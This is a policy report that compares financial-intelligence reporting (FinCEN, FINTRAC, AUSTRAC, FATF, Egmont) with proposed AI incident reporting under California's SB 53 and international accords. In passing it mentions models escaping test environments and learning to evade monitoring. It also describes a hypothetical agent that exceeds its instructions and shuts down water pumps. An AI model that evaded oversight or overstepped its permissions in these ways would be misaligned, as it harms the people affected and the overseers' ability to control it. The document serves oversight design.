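The simplest of the three uses of transfer reports in FinCEN's 2006 study is a search for a known subject. A detective who has a suspect's name looks for reports that mention it, but an exact search misses misspellings. FinCEN's analysts had more than fifteen ways of searching for near matches. One of them, the Levenshtein distance, counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one word into another, so "Jon Smyth" is two changes from "John Smith". A looser search finds more misspellings but also returns more reports about other people.

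The second use is matching one whole set of data against another. FinCEN's analysts could, for instance, compare reports with the government's list of people who have died. This would reveal an account opened last month in the name of a man who died in 2001, even though nobody had asked about him.

The third is link analysis, which looks for details that different records share. FinCEN's *Potential Analytical Value of Cross-Border Funds Transfer Reports*, an appendix to the study, describes one subject who appeared in two cash reports and one suspicion report. Together, the reports gave three addresses, two bank accounts and two Social Security numbers. Transfer records added three addresses, two phone numbers and three transfers to an associate whom none of the reports had named.

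FinCEN chose this example to promote collecting transfer reports, and the example does not show that the associate had done anything wrong. The appendix warns that link analysis produces false positives, partly because transfer records lack unique identifiers such as Social Security numbers. An experienced analyst still has to decide whether two people who share a phone number are working together or just live at the same address.

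Analysts can also search for a pattern without starting from a name. Many people sending money to one recipient might indicate terrorist fundraising, an informal money transfer business or wedding gifts.

When a suspicious pattern points to one area, the US Treasury can require extra reports from businesses there for a limited time. Analysts noticed odd transfers to Colombia from money transfer shops in Washington Heights, New York. In August 1996 the Treasury ordered 12 money transfer firms and their 1,600 agents in the New York area to report every cash transfer to Colombia above $750. It renewed the 60-day order six times and extended it to more firms. About 900 money transfer businesses stopped operating. The appendix credits the orders with a 30% fall in the flow of drug money to Colombia, though some of the money presumably took other routes.

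An AI agency could use the same tool. If one developer reported a new way for models to escape their test environments, the agency could order every developer to search its logs for that method within 60 days. This would burden developers less than a permanent duty to report every odd action by a model, and it would find incidents that they had missed.

### Who may search the reports

Australia and the United States let outside investigators search their databases directly, and thousands of officials do so. The United States has given some agencies more than search access. By 2006, FinCEN was giving the FBI a copy of its whole archive, which the FBI loaded into a system holding its own case files and other agencies' data. According to the FBI, searches that might once have taken days or months then took minutes or seconds.

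Canadian police cannot search FINTRAC's database. FINTRAC's analysts read and combine the reports, and pass information to police only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that it would be relevant to investigating money laundering, terrorist financing or certain other threats. Police can send FINTRAC names of interest, but FINTRAC decides what to disclose. In the early 2020s it made roughly 2,000 disclosures a year. Because banks report customers without a warrant, this arrangement protects those customers from casual police searches. It also makes detectives depend on analysts who may not know why an obscure name matters.

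The Canadian arrangement suits AI incidents better. Letting investigators search reports directly is most valuable when thousands of them each know a few names that might appear among millions of reports. Few officials would have a reason to search 50 reports about frontier models, and wide access would be risky because those reports might describe how to defeat a developer's defences. An agency could instead send each report to the officials who can act on it. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be the best ones to receive information in their own fields.

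### Telling filers what their reports achieved

A bank that files a suspicion report usually hears nothing more about it, so it has difficulty learning which reports were useful and may keep sending unhelpful ones. FIUs have reason to say little, because each person who knows about an investigation could reveal it, and bank staff might treat a customer differently if they knew the police were interested.

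Australia tries to solve the problem by having some bank analysts work alongside government analysts on shared cases. They do this through the Fintel Alliance, which AUSTRAC set up in 2017 and whose members include the largest banks, money transfer companies, police forces and the tax office. The bank analysts then help to write guides for the rest of the industry.

In 2020, Commonwealth Bank found that more than 8,000 of its customers had received several small deposits in three months with potentially abusive messages in the description field. Some senders were people whose former partners had blocked their calls. Few other banks had thought to check for such messages, so in 2021 the Alliance published a guide to help them find threats and abuse sent through payments.

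The closest AI equivalent to the Fintel Alliance is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several leading developers. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop the US standards agency held on 14 May, lists what Forum members exchange: weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum has no role in compulsory incident reporting. Because it is run by the industry, unlike the Fintel Alliance, an agency that wanted Australian-style cooperation would need its own analysts to take part in these exchanges.

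The slides also advise governments to design information sharing so that it does not accidentally trigger a duty to report. A developer that feared this might stop warning its competitors about weaknesses. The law could state that telling another developer about a flaw does not create a duty to report, but that the duty still applies to any incident the flaw has already caused.

To encourage participation, Kolt and colleagues propose giving shared safety information only to developers that contribute some. That makes sense for detailed research on safeguards, but it would be a mistake for urgent warnings. A developer that shares nothing may still be running a model with the same fault, and people outside the company would suffer if the model escaped.

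If a cloud company reports a suspicious customer, the law should bar it from tipping off the customer, as it does with banks. A developer reporting on itself may instead have to keep the report from its own model, if the model has learned to evade monitoring. A report explaining how staff caught the model should stay out of any system the developer's agents can read and out of the text used to train later models.

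### The risk of a central store

In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicion reports, which described about $2 trillion in transactions between 1999 and 2017. The source was Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a senior FinCEN adviser with authorised access, who was later sentenced to six months in prison. It was clearly in the public interest to reveal that large banks had kept moving money for customers they suspected. But the stories also exposed unproven suspicions, and banks learned that their frankest writing could appear in the press.

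The leaked documents made up less than 0.02% of the suspicious activity reports filed with FinCEN between 2011 and 2017. An AI agency's whole collection might fit on one memory stick. It could include undiscovered weaknesses in widely used software, working methods of escape, and details of how developers guard their models' weights. These would be more useful to a hostile government than most bank reports.

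A small agency has some advantages in protecting its files. It could know everyone who reads them by name. It could also keep only a short description of each event while the developer stored the technical evidence, sealed against changes, for analysts to examine on the developer's premises. But the developer might go out of business or lose the evidence, so a third party should hold a copy of the most important records.

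SB 53 allows wide sharing inside government, which adds to the risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that officials must consider the risks to trade secrets and public safety when they share a report. An agency could reduce those risks by writing a short version of each report for recipients who do not need the technical details.

### California's receiving office

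The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's disaster response, has set up an online portal for reports under SB 53. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents confidentially. Large developers use the same portal to send summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The portal comes under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a part of Cal OES that handles threats to computer systems.

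The proposed staff is very small. The Governor's budget for 2026–27 included two positions and $618,000 a year for the reporting system, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). That is less than the three positions and $668,000 proposed in the same budget to help cities and counties plan the evacuation of pets. The state's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, was to get $2.2 million and eight positions, four times as many as the office that receives the reports.

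Two people could probably read everything submitted. Suppose ten large developers each send a summary every quarter and the state receives 30 incident reports a year. At 20 hours per document, the reading would take 1,400 of the 3,200 hours that two people work in a year. But an incident that needed four investigators for three months would take another 1,600 hours, nearly all the remaining time, so a second serious incident that year would have to wait.

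Cal OES has some AI expertise. It planned to hire two people with technical AI skills on temporary contracts to write a guide to AI and cybersecurity, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025), though that is separate work. Michael Chen, who helped write the report on carrying out SB 53 that Ziosi and colleagues published in November, has since joined the office from Oxford University. The state could also borrow expertise. California's governor has ordered agencies to speed up work on two new laws, one creating a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and the other a register of AI auditors. An auditor should not investigate an incident at a developer that has paid it in the past.

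The NIST slides distinguish reporting, which tells an authority that something has happened, from response, which contains the damage, and warn against assuming that a duty to report can substitute for the ability to respond. As an emergency office, Cal OES already works with local governments and emergency services at all hours, which would be valuable if a model attacked a water company. It is more likely to fall short on investigation than on software. Although it has spent $456.6 million since 2019 on replacing the state's emergency call system and has moved the completion date from 2022 to 2030, that project connects about 450 call centres, and a portal for a few dozen reports would be much simpler.

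SB 53 also lets California hand over much of this work to the federal government. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent, and a developer can then declare that it will follow the federal version. Under the statute, the federal rules do not have to require a report to California. The state could therefore stop learning of incidents at companies based there unless it first secured an agreement to receive copies of the reports.

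### Other possible agencies

Kolt and colleagues say that a government body receiving reports must be able to protect sensitive information, understand it, act on it and do so impartially. No existing body is strong in all four areas.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the US Department of Commerce, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST writes standards and does not fine anyone, so a developer might speak to CAISI more freely than to a regulator, much as pilots report to NASA rather than to the authority that licenses them. But CAISI cannot compel a developer to report or answer questions, and its priorities can shift with the administration, which gave CAISI its current name and a new mission in 2025.

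The EU AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, of which the Office is part, has been able to demand documents from developers, access models to evaluate them, appoint outside experts to help and impose fines. The Office had more than 100 staff in 2025, but they also write guidance and oversee other parts of the AI Act. Because the same institution receives the reports and imposes the fines, developers' lawyers will review each report carefully before submitting it.

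The UK AI Security Institute probably has the deepest technical experience of the four. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, over 100 times what California proposed for its reporting office. It tests models under voluntary arrangements, including for whether they could help with cyberattacks and weapons. No British law requires frontier developers to report incidents to the institute.

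| Body | Experience of testing models | Can demand information | Can punish developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Little | Only the reports SB 53 requires | No, but the Attorney General can |
| CAISI | Substantial | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Growing | Yes | Yes, through the Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | Substantial | No | No |

Giving legal powers to a body that already has technical staff would be easier than building a technical staff inside a body that has only the powers. In the United States, this favours CAISI, provided that Congress gave it the right to receive reports, protected their confidentiality and left punishment to another body. Cal OES could continue to handle emergencies in California.

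### A form for AI reports

SB 53 requires incident reports to include only a few facts. A more useful reporting form would have fixed fields for the facts officials need to compare and free text for the explanation.

| Field | What the developer enters |
|---|---|
| Report number | The numbers of any earlier reports on the same event |
| Contact | An engineer whom officials can call at any hour |
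| Model | The exact version, and whether it was in training, testing, internal use or public use |
| Dates | When the event began, when anyone or any software first noticed it, and when the developer judged it reportable |
| Type of event | One or more choices from a list, such as theft of weights, escape from a test, entry into another organisation's systems or false records, plus "other" |
| Task and limits | What the model had been told to do, what it had permission to use and which safeguards were off |
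| Account of the event | Free text that separates what staff know from what they suspect |
| People affected | Who they are and whether the developer has told them |
| Current state | Whether the event is over, and what the developer has changed or shut down |
| Seriousness and confidence | A rating for each, with the explanations that staff have ruled out |
| Evidence | Which logs exist, who can alter them and how long the developer will keep them |
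| Risk elsewhere | Whether other developers' models could fail in the same way |
| Restricted details | Passages that contain trade secrets or would help an attacker |

Officials could use the three dates to identify delays that a single date would not show. In the Hugging Face case, they could have asked what OpenAI did between the first irregular activity in May and its discovery in July.

A developer cannot fill in all of this on the first day. The NIST slides warn against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Developers have an interest in longer deadlines, but early accounts of an incident are often wrong. The agency could ask for the contact, model, type of event, current state and people affected within 24 hours, and for the rest within a month. As with FinCEN's critical fields, the agency should accept "unknown" as an answer in the first report, but not in the final one.

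A compute report needs a different form. It would cover the developer or customer, its owners, the location, the type and number of chips, the start and expected end of the run, the chip-hours and the estimated total compute. Software could check some of these figures against one another. Suppose a developer reports a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that used 20 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Even at that peak, the chips could have performed only

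20 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

so at least one figure is wrong. Many chips run about twice as fast with less precise numbers, so the form would also have to ask which number format the developer used. Like the bank checks, this one would miss a false report whose figures agreed.

### Analysing dozens of reports

Most of an FIU's methods would be unnecessary for an agency that receives a few dozen event reports a year. Its staff could find a developer's name in 30 reports without software. Link analysis would also add little, because 30 reports form only 435 pairs, and two analysts could discuss them all in a few weeks. By comparison, the 4.8 million suspicion reports filed in the United States in a year form about 11.5 trillion pairs.

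Statistical analysis of incident reports would not help the agency much. CBS News reported that OpenAI once disclosed six incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour together. If OpenAI's next batch contained nine, nobody could tell whether its models had become harder to control, its monitoring had improved or the increase was due to chance.

Matching would still be useful, because it depends more on having a second source than on the number of reports. The agency could compare developers' reports with complaints from hacked companies, alerts from cybersecurity agencies and reports from the public. After the Hugging Face attack, a report from the victim could have reached the agency before one from OpenAI. If no developer's report matched an attack, the agency would have a reason to make inquiries.

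Aviation is a better model for the main work. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents individually, collects the flight recorders and wreckage, and tries to establish the cause. It has about 400 staff and cannot fine anyone. The airline and the manufacturer usually take part because they know the aircraft best, but the Board writes the conclusions, and American law keeps its findings of probable cause out of lawsuits for damages. The Board then recommends changes to prevent the same accident on other aircraft. An AI agency could divide the work the same way, with the developer's engineers explaining their systems and the agency deciding what went wrong.

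Aircraft investigators have had decades to learn how metal fails and how pilots make mistakes. Nobody can yet find the cause of a model's behaviour by examining its weights, as an engineer can find the cause of an engine failure by examining a cracked turbine blade. An investigation might establish what a model did and which safeguard failed without explaining why the model acted as it did, but that would often be enough to repair the safeguard.

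The methods that serve little purpose across reports are useful within a single incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. If 300 agents each took 100 actions an hour for 60 hours, the logs would contain 1.8 million actions. At ten seconds per action, one person would need 5,000 hours to read them, or about three years of full-time work. Investigators would have to use software to trace which agents exchanged messages, shared passwords or worked from the same computer, much as FinCEN traces shared addresses. They might also use an AI model to read the logs, but preferably not one from the developer under investigation.

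Link analysis is also useful for compute reporting, where an agency might receive hundreds or thousands of reports from cloud companies. Ten customers with different names might share a director, a payment account or a store of training data, and an agency would need to see such links to discover that one developer had split a training run among ten providers. The same agency could therefore use investigators for event reports and a small FIU-style database for compute reports.

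### Access to models and records

A written report is only the developer's account of an incident. To test that account, analysts would need the original logs, including the model's intermediate reasoning if the developer records it. They would also need the monitoring system's alerts, staff decisions about them and the instructions the model received. If the developer's agents could alter its logs, the analysts should compare those logs with records held elsewhere, such as those of the cloud company or the victim.

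Analysts should be able to run the same version of the model, with the same tools and safeguards, in a sealed copy of the environment where the incident occurred. Developers update models often and may delete old versions, so the law would have to require them to preserve the version involved as soon as they discover an incident. A single run would prove little, because a model can respond differently to the same instructions. If a failure occurred on average once in 200 attempts, analysts would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer would probably have to supply the computing power.

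The agency would seldom need its own copy of a model's weights. Its analysts could work on the developer's premises or through a secure connection, which would avoid creating another target for thieves. They would still need the right to choose their own tests and to interview engineers without a manager present. European officials can now demand access to a model, but SB 53 gives Cal OES no such right.

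## Exchanging reports between countries

A company can develop a model in one country, train it in a second and sell it in a third, so the government that receives an incident report may not be the one that most needs it. Governments had the same problem with bank reports and dealt with part of it by agreeing on what each country should collect, then letting their financial intelligence units (FIUs) pass information to one another.

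### Common standards for national systems

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in 1989, with 16 members. It issued 40 recommendations the following year. The first version let countries either require banks to report suspicions or merely permit it. A 1996 revision called for mandatory reporting, and a 2003 revision called for every country to set up a financial intelligence unit (FIU). Although the recommendations are not a treaty, more than 200 countries and territories have now committed to them.

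The standards give governments a lot of discretion. FATF (2012) accepts that countries "cannot all take identical measures", so Australia and the United States can belong to the same system while collecting such different reports. In the current FATF numbering, Recommendation 20 requires firms to report suspicions promptly, Recommendation 29 requires an FIU to receive and analyse the reports, and Recommendation 40 requires authorities to cooperate with their foreign counterparts. None of these requires firms to report every transfer.

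Officials from other countries check each country's progress in a *mutual evaluation*. They grade its laws against the 40 recommendations, then visit and grade how well the system works in practice on 11 outcomes. One outcome is whether the authorities use suspicion reports effectively to detect and investigate crime, according to a guide from the Isle of Man's gambling regulator, the GSC.

The FATF cannot fine countries with poor grades, but it can name them publicly. In June 2000 it named 15 countries and territories as uncooperative, and several soon changed their laws. It now keeps a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses under monitoring, and a "black list" of those it considers dangerous enough for banks elsewhere to apply extra checks or stronger measures. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that capital inflows fall by an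 average of 7.6% of GDP when a country joins the grey list. The exact figure is doubtful because listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, but the threat of listing is clearly serious.

### One request between two FIUs

FIUs exchange information mainly through the Egmont Group, which began in 1995 as an informal meeting in Brussels and now runs an encrypted network for its members. Under the Group's charter, membership is a privilege that brings obligations (Egmont Group, 2022).

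Suppose an Australian bank reports a Sydney importer that has paid A$400,000 to a company in Geneva for goods that never arrived. AUSTRAC wants to know who owns the Geneva company.

1. AUSTRAC writes to MROS, the Swiss FIU, over the Egmont network. It gives the names, the payments, the suspected fraud and the link to Switzerland, and explains how it will use the answer and how soon it needs one. Guidance from Egmont Group (2025) warns against "fishing expeditions", so AUSTRAC could not ask for a list of every Australian with an account in Geneva.
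2. MROS searches its database and, if necessary, gets records from the Swiss bank. Under CFATF's *Recommendation 40*, a copy of the FATF text from its Caribbean regional body, MROS should not refuse because the case also involves tax or because banks owe their customers secrecy.
3. If MROS cannot answer within 30 days, it should consider sending an interim reply.
4. MROS answers that the company belongs to the importer's brother, and that most of the money went to Singapore the day after it arrived.
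5. AUSTRAC needs MROS's consent before it gives the answer to the police. In an urgent case it can ask for that consent in the original request.
6. If MROS asks, AUSTRAC tells it how useful the information was.

The answer is intelligence rather than evidence, so Australian prosecutors who want the bank records for a trial must usually request them again through a separate legal process. AUSTRAC also has to send a new request to Singapore. If the money passed through three countries in three days and each FIU took 30 days to answer, AUSTRAC would be about three months behind the money.

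The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange between Financial Intelligence Units* (2022) contains rules on refusals, confidentiality and secure channels. Members must follow these rules and the group's charter. They are encouraged, but not required, to follow the more detailed advice in its *Operational Guidance for FIU Activities and the Exchange of Information* (2013).

The Group can suspend a member that breaks the binding rules. It suspended Nigeria's FIU in 2017, partly because of concerns about how it protected confidential information, and readmitted it in 2018 after Nigeria passed a law making the FIU independent. In 2011 the Group threatened to suspend Switzerland, whose FIU, MROS, could not give foreign counterparts even basic details such as account numbers. Switzerland changed its law in 2013, but until 2021 MROS still could not demand a bank's records solely because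 a foreign FIU had asked, so before then the second step of AUSTRAC's request might have failed.

### Good laws and weak results

Members of the Egmont Group made 22,538 exchanges in 2017, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Global exchange*. The Group then had 164 financial intelligence units (FIUs), so each made about 137 exchanges on average. American firms alone filed about two million suspicion reports that year. This comparison understates cooperation because one exchange can draw on many reports and European FIUs have their own network. Even so, most reports probably never leave the country that collected them. The Group has been preparing a plan that could require more systematic exchange, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange*.

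The FATF's grades show that countries find it easier to pass laws than to make them work. Its 2022 review found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted the 40 recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. About half had the necessary laws on the transparency of company ownership, but only 9% were applying them effectively.

Rich countries can also ignore the standards for a long time. The FATF told countries in 2003 to extend reporting to lawyers, accountants and estate agents, but Australia, one of its earliest members, did not do so until July 2026. In 2016, FATF assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its results on company ownership, but the FATF did not put it on either list.

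### What exists for AI

Governments have begun to develop a common form for reporting AI incidents, but they have no equivalent of the Egmont network. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. Countries would use the same criteria but keep their own laws and responses, an approach similar to the FATF's. The OECD also separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could, so the framework covers near misses. The OECD's *AI Incidents* argues that reporting must be "consistent and interoperable globally". But no company has to send the OECD a report, and nobody evaluates whether countries use the criteria.

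In 2024, national AI institutes formed a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, but not China. The institutes mainly compare methods and test models together, which is a useful basis for cooperation but different from warning one another about an incident.

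In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, somewhat like the FATF, and convene governments when models reach dangerous capabilities. Neither the United States nor China signed.

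The Paris Call of 9 November went into more detail. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls immediate results on incident reporting urgent. In the full text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories say they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They promise less in the sentences that follow, where they "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadline for an alert and name no office to receive it. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacks teeth.

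The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and describes the Call as still open. The Dutch page, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France put the totals at 18 national leaders and 11 leaders of AI companies. Neither published list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, Google, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a separate set of ten principles in December. Those principles are company pledges about responsible development, so they do not give governments a way to exchange reports.

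On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He asked countries to "begin discussions", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint of the UN's own news report. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted the framework ready within a year and also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework needs independent oversight and that AI companies must be accountable, as makers of aircraft and medicines are, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A Secretary-General cannot oblige countries to negotiate, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

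### An incident that involves three countries

Suppose a Californian company rents chips in Malaysia and trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which it sells worldwide. An Australian water company uses an agent based on the model to schedule maintenance. The agent exceeds its instructions and shuts down pumps for six hours. The damage costs A$20 million, but nobody is hurt.

The company would already have notified the European Commission of the training run, because it sells the model in Europe. The US Commerce Department might know from exporters' monthly reports where the chips are. Australia would have received neither the notification nor the reports. The table shows who would have to report the incident itself, and how that changes if someone dies.

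| Who would report | To whom | Nobody is hurt | Someone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | California | No, unless the model also deceived the developer | Yes, within 15 days, if the developer lost control of the model |
| Developer | US federal agencies | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Developer | EU AI Office | Probably not | Unclear, because the death was outside Europe |
| Developer | Australia | No AI-specific duty | No AI-specific duty |
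| Water company | Australia's cyber agency | Within 12 hours, if this is a serious cyber incident | The same |
| Data centre | Malaysia | Apparently not | Apparently not |

Australia is most likely to get an early report from the water company, under a law on critical infrastructure. But that law deals with unauthorised access and interference, and the water company gave the agent its access. The company also has only part of the evidence. To find out why the agent acted as it did, Australian officials would need the developer's logs and the exact version of the model, which they would get only if the developer chose to share them. OpenAI took a month just to tell Australia about the Medicare portal breach.

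A death would lead to a report to California's state government. California may pass the report to the US federal government, but its law does not mention foreign governments. Australia would have to ask the federal government for the report, and no equivalent of Recommendation 40 discourages a refusal. Water companies in other countries might be running the same version of the model, and no agency is responsible for warning them.

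A simple improvement would be to require developers to notify the country where the harm occurs at the same time as their own government. Investigations could then follow aviation practice. When an aircraft crashes abroad, the country where it crashed notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built and where its operator is based, and each may send a representative to the investigation. Under a similar rule, if an American developer's model caused harm in Australia, Australia would lead the investigation and American officials would take part, with help from the developer's engineers.

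### Whether AI can follow finance's route

The FATF's history is the main reason for optimism. It began with 16 members and persuaded most of the world to adopt its standards, because banks everywhere need access to the large financial markets. AI depends on even fewer countries. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of known large AI clusters and China about 15%, though its data covered only a fraction of the world's total. A government that controls chips or has many customers can set conditions for access to them. The EU already does this through its AI Act, which applies to foreign developers that sell in Europe. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain access to markets, and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants the power to cut off a model in an emergency to be "a condition of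 the sale".

The FATF's pressure works best on countries that need something from its leading members, and the United States has been one of those leaders from the start. For AI, the most important reports would come from the United States and China. No other country has enough chips to put much pressure on the United States. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less left to threaten China with. Pressure would fall mostly on countries with few frontier developers and little say in the rules. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first global meeting on AI governance in July had never taken part in any discussion of the subject.

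In finance, the United States and China have accepted the same standards since China joined the FATF in 2007, but China apparently found it harder to join a common channel for exchanging information. Its FIU was still outside the Egmont Group when the FATF evaluated the country in 2019, and exchanged information through separate agreements with individual FIUs.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for AI. When AUSTRAC tells MROS about an importer, neither country gives away much of value to a rival. A report on an escaped model might describe a flaw that the recipient could use against other companies, or show how far ahead a developer is. Governments would be reluctant to send such a report to an adversary, whatever the confidentiality rules.

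Geelhoed and Hoving (2021), in *Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations*, describe FCInet, a system that financial investigators use to send one another coded "filters" of the people in their files. Like the comparison of customer lists that Egan and Heim suggest for cloud companies, this reveals only the names that both sides hold. AI agencies could use it to find a developer that had split a training run among several countries. To warn one another about a new kind of failure, they would still have to describe it.

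Governments could agree to share a short alert that leaves out the method. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, they took only five months to produce a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, which both the United States and the Soviet Union signed. It requires countries to report the time, place and nature of an accident and how radiation may spread, but not the reactor's design secrets. Governments could similarly use an AI alert to report which systems were at risk and how to protect them. However, they would have less incentive to send one. Instruments at a Swedish power station had detected Chernobyl's radiation before the Soviet government announced the accident, so governments knew they could not hide a large release for long. An escaped or stolen model may leave nothing that a neighbouring country can measure.
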